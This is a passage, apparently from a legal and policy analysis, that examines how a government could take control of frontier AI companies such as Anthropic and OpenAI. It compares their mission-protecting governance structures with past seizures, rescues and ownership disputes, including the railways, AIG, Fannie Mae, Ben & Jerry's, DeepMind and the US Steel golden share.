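| Allocation of a supplier's computing power | Stays, with less computing power to direct | Unchanged | Unchanged | Probably nothing to the AI company |
| Plant seizure | Stays, but does not run the seized facility | Unchanged | Chooses directors who cannot run the facility | Fair rental |
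| Emergency economic powers | Stays, but cannot make the blocked deals | Unchanged | Unchanged | Usually nothing |
| Taking a copy of the weights (needs a new statute) | Stays, with no say over the government's copy | Unchanged | Keeps its appointment rights | The company's loss, which is hard to measure |
| Taking ordinary shares (needs a new statute) | Stays, unless the shares carry enough votes | Unchanged | Keeps its special shares; the OpenAI Foundation could lose its investment | Market price |
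| Taking Class T or Class N stock (needs a new statute) | The government can replace most or all directors | Unchanged until the new controller has it amended | Loses control; the OpenAI Foundation keeps its investment | Disputed, perhaps close to zero |
| Act of Congress moving the company's assets to an agency | Stays, with little left to manage | Unchanged | Keeps its rights over a company that holds mainly a claim for money | Market value of the assets |

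## What happened to boards in past seizures and rescues

The United States government has taken over large companies several times, in wars and in financial crises. In operating seizures, such as Truman's failed attempt to take over the steel mills, it ran the business but left the shares alone, and the directors kept their seats but had little to decide. In other cases the government took the shares, or the legal powers that go with them, and could then replace the directors.

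| Company | Legal basis | Who managed it | What the board and shareholders kept | Who sued, and the result | How control returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Railways, 1917–1920 | Army funding act of 1916 | A federal director general | Ownership, their boards and a guaranteed rent | North Dakota challenged federal freight rates and lost | Congress ended federal control on 1 March 1920 |
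| Montgomery Ward, 1944 and 1945 | Wartime labour law of 1943 and the President's war powers | The Commerce Department, then the Army | Ownership, the board and every site not seized | The government sought a ruling that the seizure was lawful, lost, then won on appeal | The Army left in October 1945 |
| General Aniline and Film, 1942–1965 | Trading with the Enemy Act | Directors whom federal officials chose | A few private holders kept their shares | A Swiss holding company sued and settled for part of the sale price | The government sold its shares |
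| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, since 2008 | Housing and Economic Recovery Act | A federal conservator | Shares without control | Shareholders lost in the Supreme Court but later won damages from a jury | It had not returned by 2025 |
| AIG, 2008–2012 | Federal Reserve Act (disputed) | A new chief executive and a partly new board | About a fifth of the equity and some votes | A large shareholder won a ruling but no money, then lost the ruling | The government sold its shares |

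### The railways and their rent

In December 1917, eight months after the United States entered the First World War, President Wilson took control of most of the country's railways. Congress had authorised him to take over transport systems in wartime. He appointed William McAdoo, his treasury secretary, as director general.

At first the companies' own managers ran the trains under McAdoo's orders. In May 1918 he put federal managers in charge. Many of them came from the same railways, but they had to give up their company posts. The directors still looked after the companies' debts and property and collected rent from the government. Congress set the rent at each railway's average operating income over the three years to June 1917. A company needed the President's approval to pay a higher dividend than usual.

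Federal control overrode state rules that conflicted with it. When McAdoo raised freight rates, North Dakota tried to hold a railway to the lower rates under state law, and the Supreme Court ruled against the state in 1919. In 1921 the Court held that a worker could not make a railway company pay for what had happened while the government was running the railway.

If the government seized Anthropic's operations on these terms, the directors might lose control of their staff until the seizure ended, because employees would take instructions from whoever was running the business. But the trustees would keep their legal powers throughout.

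### Montgomery Ward's resistance

Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department-store company based in Chicago, fought its seizure. The War Labor Board, which handled wartime labour disputes, ordered the company's chairman, Sewell Avery, to extend a union contract. Avery disliked unions and refused. In April 1944 President Roosevelt told the Commerce Department to take over the company's Chicago premises. Avery would not leave, so two soldiers carried him out of his office. The department withdrew within two weeks, after the workers voted to keep the union.

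The dispute continued, and in December Roosevelt sent the Army into Ward sites in seven cities. He relied partly on the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, which allowed the government to seize plants that produced goods needed for the war. The government asked a federal judge in Chicago to confirm that the seizure was lawful. He ruled in January 1945 that it was not, because a retailer distributed goods rather than producing them, but he let the Army stay during an appeal. An appeals court reversed his decision in June by two votes to one. The Army left in October, after the war had ended, and the Supreme Court later set aside the appeals court's decision without deciding whether the seizure had been lawful.

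Avery kept his position and led the company until 1955. So a defiant chairman can keep his job after an operating seizure, provided that the people who elect the board still support him. The court case gives directors less reason to think they can resist. The Army held the sites for about ten months, and the judge's ruling against it had no practical effect in the months before the appeals court reversed it. The dispute over whether a shop "produces" anything resembles one a court might face over whether model weights are "materials" under today's statutes.

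### General Aniline's government directors

General Aniline and Film made dyes, chemicals and photographic film in the United States. American officials believed the German chemical company IG Farben secretly controlled it through a Swiss holding company. In February 1942 the Treasury took the great majority of its shares under the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress had strengthened after Pearl Harbor. The shares soon passed to the Alien Property Custodian, an office that managed enemy property, and after the war to the Justice Department.

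The company remained an ordinary corporation, with a certificate of incorporation, a board and some private shareholders. Federal officials voted the shares to elect the directors they wanted. The company's rules already let the majority shareholder choose the board, so officials didn't need to change them.

The Swiss holding company, later called Interhandel, sued in 1948 to get the shares back, denying that it was a front for IG Farben. A judge dismissed the case because Interhandel had not produced certain bank records, which Swiss law restricted it from releasing. The Supreme Court revived the case in 1958. The government could not sell the shares while the claim was pending, so the lawsuit helped keep the seized company in government hands until Congress changed that rule in 1962. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, agreed to a settlement in 1963. The government sold its shares in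 1965 for about $329 million, and Interhandel received roughly $120 million of that.

A government that took Anthropic's Class T share or OpenAI's Class N stock could use the same method, but a settlement like Interhandel's would be hard to reach. Interhandel could accept part of the sale price because it had an investment to recover. Anthropic's trustees have no investment to recover, and a government could sell the company's ordinary shares and keep the Class T share.

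### The conservator at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, which frees the lenders to make more loans. Congress created both companies to support housing, but private shareholders owned them by 2008, when falling house prices brought them close to collapse. That July, Congress passed the Housing and Economic Recovery Act, which created the Federal Housing Finance Agency and let it act as conservator for either company. The agency took over both in September.

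Officials made clear to the two boards that they would go ahead with or without consent, and both consented. Consent was safer for directors than resistance, because the Act protected them from liability to shareholders and creditors for agreeing to a conservatorship in good faith. A company could ask a judge to remove the conservator, but only within 30 days.

The Federalist Society's *Courthouse Steps Decision Webinar* explains that the Federal Housing Finance Agency, as conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, takes over the companies' rights and the powers of their directors, officers and shareholders. The agency replaced both chief executives, then later appointed new boards and gave them back some everyday work. The new directors owe their duties to the conservator and have only the powers it delegates to them. In March 2025 the agency's director, Bill Pulte, removed more than a dozen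 directors and made himself chairman of both companies.

The Act also forbids courts to "restrain or affect" the conservator's use of its powers. Shareholders challenged this limit in court after the agency and the Treasury agreed in 2012 that the Treasury would receive nearly all of the companies' profits. *Three Views of the Administrative State* (Nielson 2021) notes that most of the profits went to the Treasury over the following years. The shareholders argued that no genuine conservator would give away a company's earnings.

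The Supreme Court decided *Collins v. Yellen* in June 2021. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds FHFA's Structure Is Unconstitutional* reports that all nine justices agreed to dismiss the claim that the agency had broken the Act. The bar on injunctions protected the agency only if it had stayed within its authority as conservator, and the Court held that it had, according to SCOTUSblog's *Collins v. Yellen*. The Act let the agency put its own interests, and through them the public's, ahead of the companies'.

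The shareholders won on a different point. The Court held that the Act violated the Constitution by allowing the President to dismiss the agency's director only for good reason. But the shareholders did not get their profits back. Justice Samuel Alito saw no reason to undo the 2012 agreement (Howe, 2021, *Despite constitutional violation, court rejects broad relief for shareholders of mortgage giants*). He sent the case back for lower courts to consider whether the restriction had harmed the shareholders, and those courts later dismissed that claim too. The main practical effect was to give the President more control over the conservator, and so over the two companies.

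Shareholders did better with a contract claim. In August 2023 a jury in Washington found that the agency had broken an implied promise in the terms of the shares and awarded shareholders about $612 million. The defendants contested the award, which will not give shareholders a vote even if they collect all of it.

No current statute lets an official put an AI company into conservatorship. If Congress copied the 2008 Act, the conservator could use the stockholder powers of Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation without taking shares from either. It could also use the founders' Class F vote, so the founders could not vote to help the trustees resist. The bar on injunctions would leave most objectors with claims for money, which would do little to protect the mission.

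### The two hours that AIG's board had

The rescue of AIG, an international insurer, comes closest to a contract takeover, because the government gained control through the terms of a loan. AIG had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage investments, and by September 2008 it was running out of cash. Its estimate of how much it needed rose from $18 billion to at least $75 billion over one weekend, and private lenders would not provide it.

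On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York offered to lend AIG up to $85 billion, at 12% interest, in return for a 79.9% stake. The government would keep this stake, which was far larger than the one it later took in Intel, even after AIG had repaid the loan. Officials stopped just below 80% because a bigger holding would probably have put AIG's assets and debts on the New York Fed's books.

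*Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (Wheeler, 2015), the trial judge's opinion in a later lawsuit, describes how AIG's board accepted a government rescue. Timothy Geithner, who led the New York Fed, gave AIG's chief executive, Robert Willumstad, about two hours to get the board's approval, and Willumstad learned that he would lose his job. The directors were independent of the government and had advice from three law firms. Eleven of the 12 voted to accept because they thought the terms, though harsh, were better for shareholders than bankruptcy.

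The Federal Reserve Board had approved a version of the AIG deal that would give the government warrants, or rights to buy shares, with no vote until it used them. Six days later, the final agreement gave the government convertible preferred stock with voting rights. AIG's ordinary shareholders never voted on the deal, and Wheeler found that officials had arranged it to avoid such a vote. One of the New York Fed's outside lawyers wrote at the time that the government was "on thin ice".

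Delaware's protection for informed and disinterested directors would probably cover an AI company's board that accepted a similar offer. Anthropic has much more cash than AIG had, but it has committed to spend more than twice its cash on computing power, so a collapse in sales could eventually leave it seeking a rescue.

### A trust that voted for the Treasury

In January 2009 the New York Fed set up a trust to hold the government's AIG shares, with three trustees to vote them. It is the closest precedent for Anthropic's trust, which also exists to elect directors and not to run the company, although the AIG trust's sole beneficiary was the Treasury. Ben Bernanke, now one of Anthropic's trustees, chaired the Federal Reserve when it approved the AIG loan.

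Officials gave respectable reasons for using a trust. The New York Fed regulated banks and helped carry out monetary policy, and running a giant insurer could have conflicted with both jobs. The New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Frequently Asked Questions* described the trustees as fully independent and free from political pressure.

The trust's terms support this only in part. Under the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Agreement* (2009), only the trustees could vote the shares, and they could elect or remove AIG's directors. They could not elect anyone who had been a director, officer or senior employee of the New York Fed or the Treasury within the previous year. The trustees and their spouses, parents and children could not work for either body.

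But the New York Fed chose the trustees, and would choose any successors, in consultation with the Treasury. It could disqualify a trustee whom it reasonably judged untrustworthy or neglectful, and the trustees needed its approval to sell any shares. The agreement also required them to vote for several specific changes to AIG's certificate. The agreement called the trust irrevocable, but the Federal Reserve Board could end the trust by withdrawing its own authorisation.

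The trustees also depended on the government for much of their information. Considine, Feldberg and Foshee (2009) told Congress in *Statement of the Trustees of the AIG Credit Facility Trust* that New York Fed staff worked inside AIG and attended its board meetings. At least at first, the trustees chose to use this staff's work instead of hiring their own analysts. They said they still applied their own judgment. They were also looking for new directors, and six joined the board that year.

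The trust didn't receive its shares until March 2009, because AIG needed clearance from regulators in all 50 states and about 140 foreign jurisdictions. By then, the New York Fed had been influencing the company for more than five months. It had installed a new chief executive, and AIG depended on it for cash.

Wheeler ruled that a Federal Reserve bank had no legal right to run a company to which it had lent money. On appeal, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *FRBNY Amicus Brief in Federal Circuit* (2015) argued that the trust was independent and that officials had not created it to get around the law. The appeals court decided the case without settling that dispute. Either way, the trustees' independence mattered less than it might have, because their duty was to serve the Treasury's interests. A trust like this would protect an AI company's mission much better if the beneficiary were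 the company's purpose and officials could neither choose nor remove the trustees.

### A vote that AIG's shareholders kept

AIG's ordinary shareholders kept one useful power, a vote on raising the number of ordinary shares the company could issue. The government wanted to convert its preferred stock into ordinary shares, and it would have needed more than ten billion new ones to own nearly 80% of the total. AIG's certificate allowed only five billion, and about three billion had already been issued.

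In June 2009 AIG proposed raising the limit on the number of ordinary shares it could issue to 9.225 billion. The proposal failed because it needed a majority of the ordinary shareholders, who voted separately from the government. But at the same meeting a wider group of shareholders approved a reverse split, which merged every 20 issued shares into one and left the limit at five billion. That reduced the number of issued shares to about 150 million, which left plenty of room under the limit for the government to convert its stock in 2011.

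Starr International, a large shareholder, had voted for the split but later claimed that officials had engineered it to get around the separate vote. The trial court found that the split's main purpose was to keep AIG on the New York Stock Exchange, which required a share price of at least $1. The appeals court let that finding stand in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (Prost, 2017). Even so, at the same meeting, the shareholders had blocked one route to conversion and opened another. An AI company's mission body could face a similar problem if its approval rights covered one kind of deal but not another with the same effect.

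### Why AIG's shareholders won nothing

Starr's controlling shareholder was Maurice Greenberg, who had run AIG until 2005. Starr sued the government in 2011, and nearly 275,000 other shareholders joined the suit. After a 37-day trial, Wheeler ruled that the government had committed an illegal exaction, which means taking money or property without legal authority. He found that the Federal Reserve Act let the New York Fed lend to AIG but not take AIG's shares as payment.

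The judge awarded the shareholders nothing. He reasoned that AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan, so the shares they lost would have been worthless. The government had made a profit of $22.7 billion, but he measured compensation by the owner's loss.

A comment in the Harvard Law Review, also titled *Starr International Co. v. United States*, argues that both parts of the ruling were vulnerable. It reads the Act's grant of "incidental powers" more broadly than the court did, so the stake might have been lawful. It also cites *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, which the Supreme Court decided a week later. In *Horne*, the government had taken raisins from growers and said that its programme had raised the price of the rest, but the Court still measured compensation by the market value of the raisins taken. If courts applied *Horne* to a rescue, shareholders might be able to claim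 the post-rescue price of their shares. Shareholders in an AI company that was healthy when the government took it would need this argument less, because nobody could plausibly call their shares worthless.

The appeals court overturned Wheeler's ruling in 2017 without deciding whether the government had acted lawfully. Judge Sharon Prost held that only AIG could decide whether to sue over the new shares, because issuing them had reduced the value of every existing share equally. The Supreme Court declined to hear Starr's appeal in March 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*.

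AIG's directors unanimously refused to join Starr International's suit against the government in January 2013, after the government had sold its AIG shares (U.S. Court of Federal Claims, *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States*, 2013). A government lawyer had threatened the company, and politicians had pressed it to stay out, but Judge Wheeler accepted the refusal as a rational business decision, according to Insurance Journal (2013). He may well have been right, since AIG had survived because of the government's loan. Still, the refusal is discouraging for anyone who expects a company's board to sue over a takeover once it is free to do so.

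Anthropic's trustees or the OpenAI Foundation might have a better claim than Starr had. Prost distinguished between a company issuing new shares, which dilutes every shareholder, and a transfer of existing shares. If the government took the Class T share or the Class N stock, the holder would have lost its own property and could probably sue in its own name. If the government persuaded the board to issue a new share with stronger powers, the claim might belong to the company, in which case the directors who had agreed to the deal would decide whether to sue.

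Starr also sued the New York Fed, arguing that it had controlled AIG and so owed other shareholders the duties that Delaware law places on a controlling shareholder. In 2014 a different appeals court rejected this argument, holding that applying Delaware's rules to the rescue would interfere with the federal interest in stabilising the economy. A federal body that took control of an AI company in a national emergency would have a strong argument for the same exemption.

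### How long each government stayed

The operating seizures were short. Federal control of the railways lasted 26 months, and the longer Montgomery Ward seizure lasted about ten months. But the government held its General Aniline shares for 23 years, two decades longer than the war with Germany. The conservatorships had lasted more than 16 years by the time Pulte made himself chairman.

The statutes explain some of this difference. Congress required the government to return the railways within 21 months of the peace treaty taking effect, and plants seized in labour disputes within 60 days of restoring normal production. The 2008 Act set no end date for a conservatorship, and the rules on enemy property delayed a sale for as long as someone was claiming the shares.

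AIG returned to private control within about four years, although there was no fixed deadline. It repaid the loan, and the government wanted to recover its money. The trust agreement also made a profitable sale an explicit aim. Officials who had taken over an AI company to control its technology would have less reason to leave, because selling the government's shares would mean giving up that control.

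### No mission body to take over

None of these companies had a body responsible for protecting its mission. The people who objected were mostly investors, and money could satisfy most of their demands. The cases therefore cannot show how a court would treat trustees who wanted to regain control rather than receive compensation. They also cannot show whether officials would leave such trustees in place, or whether the trustees would keep resisting after a government department offered them assurances about safety.

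Avery is the clearest example of a company leader who refused to give in, but he was defending his own authority over his workforce. His case is weak evidence of how the chair of a charitable trust would act when facing a claim that national security was at stake.

Congress wrote a public purpose into the charters of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. That did not help the companies keep the government out, because officials could say they were protecting the mortgage market better than the companies had. Officials who seized a frontier AI company would probably make the same argument about safety. Unlike Fannie and Freddie, OpenAI and Anthropic would have somebody outside the board whose job was to dispute it.

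The US government returned the railways' tracks and trains in 1920, and later returned the steel companies' mills. An agency that seized Anthropic could return its offices and still keep a copy of every model.

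## What happened to mission boards when the owner changed or the government bought in

Unlike the seized railways and insurers, Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company from Vermont, had a board that existed to protect a mission from the company's owner. The consumer goods group Unilever accepted that board when it bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. Unilever and the board kept most of their disagreements private for about 20 years, then fought in public from 2021. By late January 2026, weeks after the company passed to a new owner, the board had no independent directors left.

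### The bargain of 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and used it to promote progressive causes. By 1999 its shares had fallen by nearly half from their peak, which attracted buyers. The directors sold the company, though the law did not force them to take the highest offer, contrary to a popular account. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) points out that Vermont had changed its law in 1998 to let directors of listed companies weigh the interests of employees, suppliers and the region, and the benefits of staying independent. Directors of a Delaware PBC have had a similar freedom since the MPower ruling, according to Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026).

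In return, they got promises about the board. It would have 11 seats, and Unilever would fill only two. The other nine directors, known as Class I directors, would choose their own successors, and nobody could remove one unless a majority of the nine asked. The board would have "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could block any licence of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity, and it would direct the company's charitable giving.

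Unilever kept every other power at Ben & Jerry's, including the choice of chief executive. The independent directors could decide certain questions, but everyone who would carry out their decisions worked for a manager Unilever had picked. Anthropic's arrangement is almost the reverse, because its trust has no say over particular decisions but helps choose the directors who appoint the chief executive.

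### Two quiet decades, then a boycott

The arrangement seems to have had some effect at first. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. By its own account, the board objected that the closure would betray the social mission, and Unilever kept the factory open.

In July 2021 the board decided to stop sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank by not renewing the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold the ice cream in Israel. The chief executive added a sentence to the announcement saying the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board didn't want that sentence, but it didn't control the company's website, so it had to send its own statement to NBC.

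The backlash fell mainly on Unilever. At least six American states with laws against boycotting Israel ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. The company's market value fell by almost $10 billion in a short period, about 30 times the $326 million it had paid for Ben & Jerry's, though it also published disappointing results that week. In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

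The board sued within days, claiming that the transfer broke the 2000 merger agreement, as Fortune (2022) reported. A judge declined to block the transfer, and the two sides settled in December, with Zinger keeping his rights. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It also agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers, and later committed to spending $2 million a year on them for at least ten years.

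The settlement led to another dispute when Unilever rejected the groups Mittal chose. An arbitrator found the rejection reasonable in March 2024. Mittal chose two more groups, and Unilever rejected those too. In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had also blocked its public statements on Gaza. The board later added a claim about a suppressed statement on President Trump. Unilever denied censoring the company.

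### A new owner and new bylaws

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as Magnum and kept a stake of just under 20%. As it took over, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting the years they had already served. That disqualified Mittal, who had joined in 2008, and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of eight directors had left, and that the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever.

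Magnum said it would appoint a new independent chair, who would then appoint the other independent directors. Under the 2000 agreement, the independent directors were supposed to make these choices. The directors also allege that Magnum changed the bylaws so it could hold board meetings without any of them, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle* (2026).

Magnum could change who was eligible to serve on the board, so it did not need to abolish the board's powers. A government could try something similar at an AI company. For example, it might leave the Class T share with Anthropic's trust but require every director to hold a security clearance, then refuse clearances to the people the trustees preferred.

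On 21 August 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). The plaintiffs were Ben & Jerry's, the Class I directors and the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity the company had funded. Castel held that neither the directors nor the foundation could sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. He acknowledged that the limits on the directors' right to sue were "in tension" with the authority the agreement gave the board, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026). But the agreement's exhaustive list of the board's powers did not include suing for the company.

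This exposes a serious flaw in the 2000 merger agreement. It entitled Ben & Jerry's to an injunction if Unilever broke its promises, but Unilever chose the chief executive and kept the powers that the board lacked, so the company that was supposed to enforce the promises answered to Unilever.

Castel did let the directors challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over the missed settlement payments. If they win on eligibility, some of them might return to the board after a long absence. Cohen said the dispute was about whether the company would "continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with" (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

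Mittal also sued Unilever for defamation in March 2026. She alleged that it had threatened to tell the public she was being ousted for financial misconduct unless she left voluntarily, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry’s Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026). In September, Magnum accused her of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", as Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reported. Whoever is right, a trustee who opposed a government should expect scrutiny at least as hostile, and the government could also open a criminal investigation.

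### DeepMind's ethics board

The founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, also asked for protections when Google bought it in 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. Google promised that an ethics board would oversee the use of DeepMind's technology and that the technology would not be used for military purposes. Google never published the board's membership, and the board reportedly met only once.

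DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal structure like a nonprofit's. They reportedly argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing. DeepMind had little leverage by then because it depended on Google for money and computing power. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year.

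In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. In 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts. In February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

After the sale, DeepMind's founders kept considerable influence over its research, and one of them, Demis Hassabis, ran the merged laboratory. But they had that influence because Google wanted to keep them, and successors whom Google valued less would not have had it. Outsiders could not tell whether Google had broken its promise about the ethics board, because the terms were private.

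### Who could sue, who paid, and what the owner wanted

Ben & Jerry's board lasted much longer than DeepMind's as an independent check, partly because its directors had a detailed written contract. Nobody knew for certain whether they could enforce it. When they sued in 2022, Unilever asked the judge to dismiss the case but settled before he ruled. The risk that the directors might be able to sue was enough to win them concessions. Castel's ruling in 2026 removed most of that risk, so Magnum now has much less reason to make concessions.

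*Social Mission Impossible*, a 2024 law review article, argued before that ruling that the two-level structure can serve the mission well but leaves it badly exposed to an unchecked parent company when there is only one shareholder. At a company with many investors, one who shared the mission might object. Unilever owned all of Ben & Jerry's, so no outside stockholder could sue.

OpenAI and Anthropic have better arrangements in this respect. The OpenAI Foundation and the two attorneys general can sue without claiming to represent OpenAI Group. Fried and Reiter report that at Anthropic, groups of stockholders that have held enough stock for long enough can enforce the trust. Those stockholders could sue if the trustees neglected the mission, though many would profit from the neglect.

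A state attorney general can help keep a charitable trust from selling a company it controls. In 2002 the trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company tried to sell it. Pennsylvania's attorney general won an injunction, and the trustees then turned down an offer of about $12.5 billion. The case suggests that the attorneys general of California and Delaware might be able to stop the OpenAI Foundation from giving up control voluntarily, though the precedent would not help against a lawful federal takeover.

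Lawsuits also cost money, and the people suing Unilever depended on it for income. In 2022, the directors alleged that Unilever had stopped paying them. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation received about $5 million a year from the company until June 2025, when Unilever cut off the funding, saying that the foundation's trustees had resisted an audit. The foundation later won permission to join the lawsuit, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*.

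Anthropic's trustees could have the same problem. Fried and Reiter understand that the trust gets a modest sum from Anthropic for its expenses, which might not pay for years of litigation against a federal department. If the company's managers had already decided to cooperate with the government, the trustees would have to ask the managers they opposed for legal fees. The OpenAI Foundation has far more money, although most of it is in OpenAI shares.

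Unilever also had a commercial reason to tolerate the board. Many customers bought Ben & Jerry's partly for its political positions, so silencing the board could have damaged the brand. That reason weakened once the board's decisions cost Unilever more than the whole brand was worth, but it has not disappeared. A group of Magnum's shareholders asked how the company would preserve the board's independence and argued that the conflict could reduce the brand's value, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

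Government officials would have little reason to care whether Anthropic kept its reputation for caution, unless they needed the researchers who joined because of it.

### The Harvard case for an override

Fried and Reiter, of Harvard Law School, think the trouble at Ben & Jerry's came from giving the directors too much protection. They call such directors "guardians", meaning self-appointed people who can override investors for the sake of a mission. Critics usually worry that guardians will do too little, because the company needs investors' money and staff want their shares to rise. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much, and harm both the investors and the mission.

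They count Ben & Jerry's as an example because the boycott ended with Zinger holding permanent rights to sell the ice cream. Their other example is OpenAI in 2023, because Altman returned and several safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors. Fried told Gioino (2026, *Harvard Law*) that the guardians' attempt to increase safety seemed to have reduced it overall.

Two cases are not many, and the Ben & Jerry's case can also be read as showing that the directors failed partly because they had too little power. If they had controlled the whole company, as OpenAI's directors did, Unilever could not have transferred the rights to Zinger without their consent. Investors might have lost more money, but the directors would have achieved what they wanted. Some of Unilever's losses also had other causes. Its chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his departure after both the boycott and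 a failed bid for the consumer business of the drugmaker GSK. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's design because of its stockholder override, which they call a "kill switch". Fried expects it to work mostly by deterrence, with trustees pushing the company in a certain direction but backing off if investors strongly object. The paper also describes a second limit on the trust's power, which applied before Anthropic's planned listing. Some board decisions could require either the approval of 61% of the directors or the consent of a particular director chosen by investors. The trust's majority of four directors out of seven was only 57%, so it could not make those decisions alone.

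Fried and Reiter accept that investors could use an override against guardians who are protecting the mission, as well as against guardians who are making a mistake. They write that a kill switch would "substantially degrade" guardians' ability to protect society and make them more likely to do too little. But they doubt that investors would use it when humanity was actually at risk, partly because investors would fear public criticism and government intervention.

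That assumption is much weaker when the government applies the pressure. Suppose the Pentagon threatened to bar its contractors from using Anthropic until the company supplied a model for mass surveillance. Investors could lose hundreds of billions of dollars, while most of the harm from the surveillance would fall on other people. Investors might vote to remove the trustees even if they agreed with them, and the government would welcome the vote.

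Anthropic's filing also came five months after the paper. If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees now hold the override, the people who can use it may care more about safety than the investors Fried and Reiter had in mind, but they too might give in to save the company.

Still, Ben & Jerry's independent directors lost their seats even though there was no override. Fried and Reiter describe them as fully insulated from investors, but Magnum removed three of them by changing the bylaws, and the rest left soon afterwards. Fried and Reiter note that the directors are challenging the legality of this. If an override with a high, published threshold is the only way to remove a mission's guardians, it may protect the mission better than a supposedly permanent board whose eligibility rules the owner can rewrite.

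OpenAI's structure could also change if the company struggled to list its shares at a reasonable valuation. Fried told Gioino that it might then ask the attorneys general to loosen the October 2025 agreement.

### Intel gave up shares but no board seats

In August 2025 the United States government agreed to buy about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that the government received no board seat. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so the purchase made the directors slightly more secure, at least formally.

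The way the deal came about is less reassuring. On 7 August Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in China. Tan met him four days later. Trump announced the stake on 22 August, and Tan kept his job. Intel had already expected to receive most of the $8.9 billion as federal grants for building chip factories, but the government now wanted shares in return.

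The Intel deal was closer to a contract takeover than to an ordinary purchase, because the government used its position as a funder. The government did not take over Intel, whose directors still ran the company, but the deal showed how quickly a board might concede a large stake while its chief executive was under attack. An AI company that had planned its data centres around federal support could face the same choice, and its mission body would have little to object to if the stake carried no votes on directors.

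### The golden share in US Steel

The government took stronger rights over US Steel without buying any ordinary shares. Japan's Nippon Steel wanted to buy US Steel for about $14 billion and needed the President's permission because foreign purchases can threaten national security. Trump allowed the deal in June 2025 on condition that the government received a golden share.

The new certificate of incorporation created a single share with no claim on profits. US Steel needs written consent from Trump, or someone he designates, before it can take certain steps, including moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, changing its name, moving production or jobs abroad, and closing certain plants. After Trump leaves office, these rights pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments. The government can also appoint one director.

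In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reportedly told the company that Trump would use his rights under the share to prevent this, and US Steel reversed its decision. The government did not need to replace any directors or go to court.

The golden share is legally similar to Anthropic's Class T share, since each is a single share that gives its holder power but no profits. A government could ask Anthropic for a golden share with the right to approve the release of new models or their sale abroad. Amending the certificate to create the share would normally need the board's approval, so the directors chosen by the trust would have a chance to refuse. But if they agreed under pressure, later directors probably could not undo it, because the terms of a golden share usually can't be changed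 without the holder's consent.

Trump got the US Steel share because Nippon needed his permission for a foreign takeover. OpenAI and Anthropic are not trying to sell themselves to foreign companies, so officials would need some other permission to bargain with, such as export licences or approval for power plants. Power plant approval might give them more leverage, because a company can usually manage without one export licence but might not be able to manage without electricity for its next data centre.

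### How a Dutch court moved the votes at Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and other products. It is based in the Netherlands, but a Chinese company, Wingtech, owned it. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to forbid Nexperia, for up to a year, from moving its assets, technology or staff without his approval. He said he feared that Europe would be unable to get the chips it needed in an emergency.

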